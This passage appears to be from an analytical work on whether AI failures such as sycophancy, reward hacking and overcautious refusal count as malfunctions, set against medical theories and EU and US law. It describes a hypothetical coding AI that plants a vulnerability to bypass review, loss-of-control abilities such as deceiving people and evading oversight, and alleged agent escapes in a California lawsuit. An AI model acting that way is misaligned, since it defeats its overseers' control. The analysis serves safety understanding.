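The catalogues do not distinguish broken parts from parts that do what training shaped them to do. The table adds this distinction for eight entries. Its verdicts come from applying the selected-function account, extended to ordinary software as before, not from the catalogues. DSA-1's entries on flattery and refusal are in *Chapter F*, which covers social interaction and communication.

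| Entry and example | Catalogue | Verdict | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive Curse Syndrome: ChatGPT's gibberish in February 2024 | *Psychopathia Machinalis* | dysfunction | small programs on the graphics chips gave wrong results |
| Cross-Session Context Shunting: ChatGPT users saw other people's conversation titles | *Psychopathia Machinalis* | dysfunction | a caching fault broke the separation between accounts |
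| Pathological Sycophancy Disorder | *Chapter F* | design feature | the entry itself blames training that rewards agreement |
| Inverse Reward Internalization: a boat circled instead of racing | *Psychopathia Machinalis* | design feature | circling earned more points than finishing |
| Shell-Induced Behavioral Override: a cooperative model turned competitive | *M-CARE* | design feature | the model had instructions to compete |
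| Tool–Interface Decontextualization: a game agent sent to gather wood destroyed other objects | *Psychopathia Machinalis* | mismatch | the label "wood" also covered things it was not meant to destroy |
| Inappropriate Refusal Syndrome | *Chapter F* | undecided | a strict threshold, an ambiguous rule or a misread word could each cause it |
| Clarification Aversion Syndrome: an agent never asked what an ambiguous request meant | *M-CARE* | undecided | the explanation comes from the agent itself |

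Both dysfunctions are faults in conventional software, which Watson and Hessami meant to exclude when they ruled out simple bugs. They list the cause of Cross-Session Context Shunting as an implementation bug. The boat comes from an OpenAI experiment with the racing game CoastRunners. It circled three buoys indefinitely, crashing and catching fire, because this scored better than completing the course. "Inverse Reward Internalization" is the closest of the three diagnoses the raters could choose, but it means pursuing the opposite of one's goals, and the boat was pursuing what its training rewarded.

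The evidence about cause is strongest for the behavioural override. Jeong had two copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns three points if both cooperate and one point if both defect. Without special instructions, they cooperated about 95 percent of the time. When Jeong told one to win aggressively and the other never to lose, cooperation fell to about 20 percent. Nothing else changed, so the instructions caused the drop. Jeong calls the result a pathology because both players ended up with fewer points. But developers train models to follow instructions, and these models did, so it is hard to call their behaviour a disorder.

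The verdict on the game agent is more tentative because it depends on a single social media post. If the agent treated the label as it was supposed to, the case is a signal failure in Fagerberg's sense.

In the last case, Hazel_OC recorded 312 instructions over 30 days and rated 76 of them as ambiguous. It asked about none of those and interpreted 54 percent of them correctly. It suggested that training had penalised it for showing uncertainty, and Jeong classifies its failure to ask accordingly. Once its instructions included a rule about asking for clarification, no work had to be redone over the next ten days. This does not confirm the explanation, because the rule would also help an agent that had never been told whether its user welcomed questions.

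### Symptoms and causes

In the seventeenth century, the physician Thomas Sydenham classified fevers by their pattern over time. Malaria, typhoid and an infection of the heart lining can all produce a fever that comes and goes, but they need different treatments. In the nineteenth century, Rudolf Virchow began to classify diseases by what was going wrong in the body's tissues. Jeong wants to classify AI disorders in the same way. Two models may both fabricate facts, one because its training data contained errors and the other because its standing instructions tell it to answer even when it is unsure. New instructions might fix the second model but would not correct what the first had learned.

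Recursive Curse Syndrome shows how a symptom-based label can lead to the wrong treatment. Watson and Hessami recommend a machine version of cognitive behavioural therapy for it, in which engineers detect contradictions in the model's reasoning and fine-tune it on corrected reasoning. Their example of the syndrome is ChatGPT's gibberish, which this therapy could not have fixed because the chips were doing the arithmetic incorrectly. The therapy might help a model whose own text draws it into a loop, but that condition has little in common with ChatGPT's beyond strange output.

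Unnecessary refusals raise the same problem. A chatbot may turn down a request to fix a leak because it mistakes plumbing for hacking. If a separate safety filter blocked the request, engineers can adjust the filter's threshold in minutes. If the refusal came from the chatbot's weights, they may need to retrain it on harmless requests that look dangerous. *Chapter F* suggests both remedies but gives no test for choosing between them. DSA-1 handles fabrication better, dividing it into several disorders, including failures to retrieve information and misreadings of the prompt.

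Jeong's classification sorts disorders mainly by where their cause lies. The "Core" is the model's weights, and the "Shell" is everything around them, such as instructions, memory and the task. Of the five categories, one covers the side effects of training on human ratings, another covers instructions that override the model's usual behaviour, and two cover memory and stable differences between models. The last combines stress responses, boundary cases and lessons about method, which have no common cause.

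Sorting disorders by location is an improvement on sorting them by symptom, because engineers who know the location know whether to change the instructions or the weights. But they still do not know whether anything there is broken. For example, a model may flatter users because training rewarded flattery, or it may lose a fact during later training. Both problems are in the weights, but developers would fix the first by changing the reward and the second by restoring the lost fact.

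A rule in *Model Medicine* shows this gap. If a model behaves badly but its internal states look normal, Jeong infers that the problem probably comes from the Shell, which includes the model's instructions. If nothing in GPT-4o had failed, this rule would point to the wrong cause, since Jeong's own case report attributes the problem to the update to the model, not to its instructions.

The evidence for the causes is also thin. Five of the seven cases that Jeong attributes to training on human ratings come from Hazel_OC. Jeong concedes that four of the conditions might be aspects of one agent's behaviour. To test this, researchers would have to look for agents that have one of these conditions without the others.

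### Whether the medical language is only an analogy

Watson and Hessami call their framework "unequivocally analogical, not literal". They do not claim that machines are conscious or suffer, and they hope a shared vocabulary will help engineers, researchers and policymakers discuss strange behaviour. Their disclaimer is a good answer to the objection that a chatbot cannot really be delirious.

Another objection is that "disorder" implies an inner fault, as Boorse and Wakefield both hold. A reader who learns that a chatbot has Pathological Sycophancy Disorder will naturally look for something broken in the chatbot, when the developer's scoring may need to change instead. Denying that the chatbot suffers is a weaker answer to this objection because it doesn't correct that impression.

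Watson and Hessami suggest that their syndromes are "not merely metaphorical" and may correspond to predictable failures inside models. One of their 20 descriptions concerns AlphaDev, a Google DeepMind system that wrote a sorting routine that returned 2, 1 and 2 when given 2, 1 and 1. They treat this error as a sign that "internal subagents" were pursuing conflicting goals, and offer Operational Dissociation Syndrome as a diagnosis. An ordinary programming mistake could produce the same output, and few people would think of subagents with conflicting goals without the psychiatric label.

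Jeong rejects the charge of anthropomorphism on different grounds, arguing that doctors and engineers both have to look after complex systems whose inner states they cannot see directly. Doctors deal with this by taking a history, examining the patient, ordering tests and following up, and engineers could do the same. Jeong calls the resemblance a "structural isomorphism".

The argument supports borrowing medicine's methods, but not its verdicts. A paediatrician examines a crying baby carefully even if the cause turns out to be teething, and the examination is useful because it can show that nothing is wrong. Jeong's withdrawn diagnosis of the Mistral model is an example of the method working well.

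*Medicine for artificial intelligence* goes further and calls its approach "not just an analogy". It argues that AI can have diseases because it resembles the brain in structure and function, citing research that found human-like representations of objects in AI models. It also compares addiction with wireheading, in which an AI manipulates its own reward signal. But two systems can represent objects similarly and still break in different ways. Wireheading may not be a breakdown, since an agent that manipulates its reward could be doing what it was trained to do.

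The catalogues are still useful for recording incidents, because a person who sees a strange answer can describe it long before anyone knows the cause. Plain descriptions such as "unnecessary refusal" would record the behaviour without implying a fault. Medicine also uses the word "syndrome" for symptoms that occur together, whether or not doctors know why. The catalogues use both "syndrome" and "disorder", but with no consistent difference in the evidence.

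### Harm caused by treatment

Doctors call harm caused by medical treatment iatrogenic. Watson and Hessami describe a similar "alignment paradox" in which efforts to make a model safe or helpful exaggerate a desirable trait. Heavy safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests, for example, and pressure to explain itself can lead it to invent reasons.

Jeong applies the idea to GPT-4o, writing that more training on human feedback worsened the disease it was meant to treat. But Jeong also finds, in the same case report, that GPT-4o was not pathologically sycophantic before the update. It would be more accurate to say the update created a problem, as a drug can in a healthy person.

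*Model Medicine* has better evidence, because researchers can compare models before and after treatment. Jeong examined six models, an original and an instruction-tuned version from each of three families. The tuning made one family less robust and another more robust, and had no effect on the third. The tuned version of Google's Gemma 2 2B correctly answered "Paris" to a factual question, which is all a standard benchmark would have recorded, but it failed 8 of 24 tests in which Jeong disturbed its workings. When it failed, it tended to produce formatting left over from its chat training.

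Treatment can clearly cause harm without causing a dysfunction. A plaster cast, for example, weakens a leg because healthy muscle shrinks when it isn't used. Gemma's fragility may be similar, since the tuning seems to have built a new ability badly rather than damaged an old one.

*Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) makes the much stronger claim that alignment causes disorders in language models, and that these disorders are an inherent part of alignment rather than an occasional side effect. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist who treats sex offenders, has met patients who can explain exactly why their actions were wrong but remain just as likely to reoffend. Their insight has become a performance for the people who monitor them. Fukui argues that alignment has a similar effect on language models.

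The evidence comes from 262 simulations in which four AI agents lived together for seven simulated days. On each turn an agent could speak to the group, whisper to one other agent or write a private monologue. In 121 of the runs, all the agents used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B under one of three sets of instructions: no system prompt, a standard safety prompt, or the safety prompt plus six ethical principles and an order to check every reply against them. Fukui measured the effect with a "dissociation index":

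*DI* = *z*(monologue) + *z*(protective words) − *z*(sexual words)

Each *z* is a standardised score, so the index rises when agents retreat into monologue, use more protective language and mention sex less. In every condition, the index was higher under the heaviest instructions than with no system prompt. In English runs without censorship, for example, the average rose from −2.41 to +1.35. In an early sample, 67 percent of the monologues produced under both the heaviest instructions and censorship expressed conflict with what the agent had just said in public. The comparable English runs with no system prompt contained none.

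The index would also rise if the agents were following instructions. An agent told to behave ethically should use more protective words and fewer sexual ones, and an agent told to check itself may well write more private reflections. Fukui constructed the index after seeing the pattern it describes, and accepts that the pattern can be explained without pathology. The conflicted monologues are more interesting, but one person did most of the coding. Telling a model to examine its own conduct also encourages it to write about inner conflict, as the therapy questions did in Khadangi's study.

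Another limitation is that Fukui varied the instructions and not the training, so the simulations cannot show that alignment training causes disorders, let alone that it always does. In the other 141 runs, secretly censoring one agent tended to increase sexual talk and private monologue, with the clearest effect in Claude 3.5 Sonnet when the agents spoke Japanese. The simulations do suggest that developers should test groups of agents as well as single models, and in more than one language.

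Developers could test the stronger claim by giving two copies of the same model different amounts of safety training, then looking for abilities that the original had and the more heavily trained copy lacks. If an instruction or a little practice brings an ability back, the training probably suppressed it, and the developers should reward caution less. If the ability does not return and they can find the part that no longer works, the training has caused a dysfunction, and they have a reason to restore the earlier weights.

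## "Malfunction" in safety reports and law

The catalogues of AI disorders have no official standing, but governments and courts also classify what goes wrong with AI systems. Their classifications affect which risks they prepare for, what companies must report and who pays for damage. "Malfunction" is one of their terms, and safety reports use it to cover much more than a machine breaking down.

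### Unreliable answers and loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), advised by nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, is the closest thing to an official summary of the science. It divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as job losses. It defines a malfunction as a system's failure "to operate as intended by its developer or user" that results in incorrect or harmful outputs or disruption.

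Safety reports use "malfunction" for two very different problems. One is unreliability, as when chatbots cite legal precedents that do not exist, tell bereaved passengers about discounts that an airline never offered, or misread an image because the lighting has changed. One study they cite found that models gave potentially harmful answers to 19 percent of medical questions. The other problem is loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it.

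Loss of control would require a system with considerable abilities, such as planning over long periods, deceiving people, evading oversight and copying itself to other computers. The system would also need a propensity to use these abilities harmfully and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. Loss of control resembles unreliability only in that somebody did not intend the result. A chatbot that gets a sum wrong is unreliable because it lacks an ability, whereas a system could escape human control only by being very good at many things.

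Even that is not true of every case, because Bengio and colleagues also consider people who might deliberately direct a system to undermine human control, out of malice or because they think AI deserves fewer restrictions. Such a system would be operating as its user intended. The phrase "developer or user" is also ambiguous when the two disagree. If a chatbot writes malware on request, it does what the user intended but not what the developer intended, so the definition alone does not settle whether it has malfunctioned.

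Mismatches appear under both headings. Bengio and colleagues list failures on unfamiliar inputs as a reliability problem, but they discuss the game-playing agent that ran past the coin under loss of control. The distinction makes sense because an image classifier that fails in unfamiliar light has lost its ability there, while the agent kept its ability and used it for the wrong goal. The remedies they discuss also differ. Looking facts up in a database makes a chatbot more reliable, but it would do little to contain a system that was evading its monitors.

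### Whether the system knew

Google DeepMind's researchers classify risks by what might prevent them. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, distinguish four areas, which can overlap:

- **Misuse.** A user instructs the system to cause harm that the developer does not want.
- **Misalignment.** The system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend.
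- **Mistakes.** The system causes harm without knowing that it will. An agent running a power grid might burn out a line because it was unaware that the line needed maintenance.
- **Structural risks.** Harm results from the interactions of many people, organisations or AI systems, and no single one of them is at fault.

Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" in a special sense. They call the reason for an output intrinsic if the system could in principle predict it, so the reason must be present in the system or its training. The model need not be able to state the reason, as long as engineers could detect it in the model's internal activity. An extrinsic reason lies in the surroundings. For example, a joke about death may be in poor taste because the user is at a funeral, which nobody told the system. Misalignment is harm that results from intrinsic reasons the designers would not endorse.

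This definition is very broad. Shah and colleagues apply it to flattery and biased loan decisions, and it would probably also cover many fabrications. If right-or-wrong grading taught a model to guess, and its internal states show that it is guessing when it invents a birthday, then the reason for the error is intrinsic. Bengio and colleagues would classify the same error as unreliability.

Misalignment and mistakes call for different remedies. Shah and colleagues suggest reducing mistakes by making systems more capable, keeping them out of situations with extreme stakes, checking their actions before they take effect, and deploying them in stages. Greater capability could make misalignment worse, because the system would pursue the wrong aim more effectively. They propose addressing misalignment through informed oversight, in which the overseers have all the information the system had when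 it produced an output and can judge correctly whether to endorse it. They admit that nobody knows whether this will work in practice.

They also divide intrinsic reasons into incorrect training inputs and flawed cognition, though they concede that the two may be hard to separate. Incorrect inputs, such as a reward for agreeing with the user, produce what philosophers of medicine would call a design feature. Flawed cognition may not be a dysfunction either. In their account of flattery, the flaw is a part of the model that infers the user's opinion and lets it influence the answer. If training kept that part because it pleased people, it is performing its function when it produces flattery.

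A broken server does not fit neatly into this scheme. The compiler bug that garbled Claude's answers was not in the model or its training, so the bad answers would presumably count as mistakes. But making the model more capable would not have fixed the bug. The omission is understandable, since Shah and colleagues are concerned with harm severe enough to affect humanity as a whole.

### Competent pursuit of an unwanted aim

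One of DeepMind's imagined scenarios is a test case for whether misalignment is a malfunction in the medical sense. Developers train a system to write software and reward it based on how many of its changes they deploy. It learns to aim for deployment instead of good code, and takes shortcuts that reviewers are unlikely to notice. Once the developers trust it with more access, it plants a vulnerability that lets it deploy code without review.

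By the definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, this is a malfunction, because the developers did not intend it. The medical theories suggest that it is not, although neither Boorse nor Wakefield has written about such a system. On Wakefield's account of function, whatever drives the system towards deployment is there because it raised the reward, and it is still performing that function. Planting a vulnerability is new, but it resembles running past the coin. The system is pursuing a trained aim in conditions where that aim no longer matches what the developers want, so this is at most a mismatch. The system has not been harmed either, so Wakefield's other condition is also not met.

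Applying Boorse's theory requires first specifying the system's goal. If the goal is the system's own continued use, the trick may serve that goal well until someone discovers it. If the goal is good code, some part of the system serves it poorly, but every copy has the same weights, so no copy falls below the average. Boorse also held that a farmer's wishes do not determine whether a hen is healthy. By the same reasoning, an AI system would not be ill merely because it harmed people or went against its developers' wishes.

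An exception would arise if earlier training had built a restraint against bypassing reviewers and later training had damaged it. The system would then have a dysfunction, and its conflict with its developers would be a symptom, much as the DSM-5 allows conflict with society to count as a disorder when a dysfunction causes it.

The word "malfunction" can therefore mislead in cases like this, because it implies that an inspection would find something broken. If every part turned out to be intact, people might be reassured about a dangerous system. Officials can still defend the word, since on Baker's definition an artefact malfunctions when it fails to do what its makers intended, but they should add that the system may be working very well.

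### Accidents in which every part works

The previous edition of the safety report, published in January 2025, also grouped unreliability with loss of control. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, criticised it from the perspective of system safety, a branch of engineering that treats safety as a property of a whole system of machines, people and procedures. Dobbe relies on the engineer Nancy Leveson, who argues that reliability was a good guide to safety when most accidents came from failed components, but no longer is, because accidents can now happen even when every component works.

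Conversely, a system can be safe even with some unreliable components. Dobbe's example is weather prediction in aviation. Forecasts are sometimes wrong, but crews can update them with live measurements, and pilots train for sudden changes.

Dobbe's example of harm from reliable components is less convincing. Accurate facial recognition can help malicious people persecute a group, but that is misuse, not an accident. Bengio and colleagues give a better example, in which AI agents mismanage a shared resource because each has an incentive to pursue its own goal, even though each may be doing what its owner wanted.

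Similarly, a pregnant woman's immune system may attack her baby's red blood cells because they carry a protein that hers lack. Her immune system is doing its job and the baby's blood was normal to begin with, but the baby may die without treatment. Boorse and Wakefield would find a dysfunction in the resulting anaemia, but not in its causes.

Theories about failed parts are therefore a poor guide to faults in how parts interact. A defender of these theories could answer that the whole arrangement is also a mechanism, which has failed. This answer works for an airline, whose managers designed its procedures to keep passengers safe, but not for AI agents from several companies that happen to meet online, because nobody designed or selected them as a group.

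Dobbe also objects to describing the results of malfunctions as "unintended harm". Ordinary users may not intend or expect the harm, but a developer who knows about a fault can foresee its effects and should prevent them. This correction is useful because unintended harm can still be foreseeable, and lack of intent is not much of an excuse for harm that could have been foreseen.

Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron because safety depends on the setting in which people use a system. That goes too far, because a hospital or school assessing a chatbot for its own setting will still want to know how often the model flatters users or makes things up in general.

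### What somebody intended

The definitions in the safety report and in DeepMind's scheme both depend on intentions. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that intentions are too ambiguous for this purpose. An intention may be an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence, or an outcome the person would have endorsed if asked. Because nobody can observe intentions directly, people can reconstruct them after something has gone wrong and describe almost any harm as "unintended". Misalignment can then be used to explain every failure, and no evidence could refute the explanation.

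For this reason Großmann denies that a bad outcome can establish misalignment by itself, since an aligned system may cause harm by accident. A system may also be misaligned without happening to cause harm. Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, in the year 2000. The system would have done just what people wanted by the standards of the time. If transformers later caused severe harm, judging the system by its consequences would make it misaligned in retrospect. Courts avoid this mistake in negligence cases by judging people on what they could have known when they acted. Großmann thinks alignment should also be judged against a target fixed in advance.

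Two OpenAI cases show why this matters. OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged flattery before the April 2025 update, so GPT-4o's flattery violated an existing standard. The goblins are harder to classify. OpenAI evidently disliked them once they had spread, but it had unknowingly rewarded them. There is no sign that it had considered them beforehand, so calling them contrary to its intentions means guessing what it would have said.

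DeepMind's definition faces the same objection because it refers to reasons that designers "would not endorse". The objection is weaker against the selected-function account because there is a record of what training rewarded, although that record sometimes fits several descriptions.

Großmann also argues that alignment is not well defined, because people's values conflict, change over time and may even change under the influence of AI systems. This is a serious problem for aligning a system with human values in general, but Großmann accepts that developers can specify narrow targets, such as a list of actions an agent may take. Engineers can test whether a system is "misaligned" with those targets, so the argument better supports writing down intentions in advance than giving up the term.

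### Incidents and defects in European law

The EU's AI Act largely avoids the problem of defining a malfunction. Under its definition, a serious incident is any "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that results, even indirectly, in a death or grave damage to someone's health, severe and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (quoted by the law firm DLA Piper, 2025). Because the definition covers incidents as well as malfunctions, a company could not easily avoid its duty to report by arguing that the system had worked as designed.

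In draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) explains that this reporting duty applies to high-risk AI systems. Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

The definition requires harm, as Wakefield's does, but to people, property or the environment instead of to the system. A latent fault like the one in Anthropic's compiler would therefore not be a serious incident until it had led to one of the four harms. This limits paperwork reasonably, but it means that regulators will learn little from near misses.

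Europe's new compensation rules use a different word, "defective". The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive. According to the law firm Covington (2025), it extends the rules to AI and other software and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products whether or not they were at fault. Member states must update their laws by 9 December 2026. According to Product Law Perspective (2026), the new rules apply to products that companies put on the market or into service after that date, and older products stay under the old rules unless they are substantially modified. That exception could matter a good deal for chatbots, since developers keep changing them.

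According to a summary by the European Parliament, a product is defective when it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, or than the law requires. The claimant does not have to prove what the developer intended. Judging products by what people are entitled to expect also avoids Boorse's difficulty with faults that everyone shares. If every chatbot fabricates, fabrication is typical, and people may come to expect it. But they may still be entitled to something better, so a court could find a whole class of products defective. To do so, the court would have to make an explicit value judgement, which Boorse wanted to keep out of his definition.

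Under the directive, a court must presume that a product is defective if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use, as when a glass bottle explodes in someone's hand. This rule works less well for chatbots. When ChatGPT produced gibberish in 2024, the malfunction was obvious but unlikely to injure anyone. If a chatbot gave a plausible but wrong dose of medicine, the error could kill a patient without looking like a malfunction.

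Compensation is also limited to death or personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data not used professionally. A lawyer fined for citing precedents that a chatbot invented would get nothing under these rules.

### Three kinds of defect in American law

American courts commonly distinguish three kinds of product defect. The American Law Institute set them out in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998), an influential summary of the law:

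- A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, however careful the manufacturer was.
- It has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks of harm, and leaving that alternative out makes the product not reasonably safe.
- It has a warning defect if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced those risks, and leaving them out has the same result.

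These categories seem similar to dysfunction, design feature and mismatch. The table compares them on cases from earlier sections. Its legal column applies the Restatement's definitions rather than reporting any ruling, and American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product.

| Case | Medical verdict | Closest kind of defect |
|---|---|---|
| A misconfigured server garbles answers | dysfunction | manufacturing |
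| Answer thrashing, if a mechanism failed | dysfunction | design, because every copy has it |
| GPT-4o's flattery | design feature | design |
| ChatGPT's goblins | design feature | none, because they hurt nobody |
| Safeguards weaken in long, intimate conversations | probably mismatch | design or warning |
| Waymo's cars enter closed lanes in spring 2026 | plausibly mismatch | design |

A manufacturing defect corresponds to a dysfunction when one unit differs from the rest, as the misconfigured server did. The correspondence does not hold for faults in the weights, because every copy matches the file the developer released and so none departs from the design. For the same reason, no single copy counts as malfunctioning under Boorse's comparison or Floridi's argument.

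A claimant might try to avoid this by arguing that training is a kind of manufacturing and that a document such as OpenAI's Model Spec is the intended design. GPT-4o's flattery would then be a manufacturing defect, and the company could not defend itself by proving it had been careful. The argument's weakness is that the Model Spec does not specify most of a model's behaviour.

The test for a design defect resembles Floridi and his colleagues' concept of misfunction, since both depend on whether a better alternative is available. GPT-4o plainly had one, because OpenAI restored the previous version in about a day. A court would have more to weigh in a case about fabrication, since the consistency check that removed many wrong answers also removed some of every model's right ones.

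Warnings correspond only loosely to mismatches. A warning can tell people which conditions to avoid, but it helps only those who can act on it. A passenger in a driverless taxi cannot steer around the cones, and somebody in despair may not heed a notice about long conversations. Many warnings, such as the one about drowsiness on a packet of antihistamines, have nothing to do with mismatch. Genorma's *Reinforced role of European standards in the context of the new Directive* points out that in Europe a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

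Florida made a complaint of this kind in June 2026, when it sued OpenAI and alleged, among other things, that the company had failed to make ChatGPT's dangers clear to the public, according to SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

The legal categories are of limited use to engineers, mainly because they concern what a company should have done differently, not what went wrong inside the product. Thrashing and flattery could both be design defects, but fixing thrashing would mean repairing a failed mechanism, while fixing flattery would mean changing a flawed reward. Engineers would not learn from a judgment against the developer which of these problems they had.

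### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026). The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes, not product defect law. It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment, left out protections it builds into its released models, and ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped.

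According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The *International AI Safety Report* defines loss of control more strictly, as having no clear path to regaining control. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days.

The Attorney General of California dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". This is the legal version of Dobbe's point about foreseeable malfunctions, and it means OpenAI would gain little by disputing whether the agents malfunctioned. If they were doing what their training had shaped them to do, the company had more reason to expect the attack. If they were malfunctioning, the state can reply that OpenAI already knew its models behaved unpredictably and should have contained them better. The state wants an injunction as well as civil penalties, and a court could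 order safer testing without deciding what happened inside the agents.
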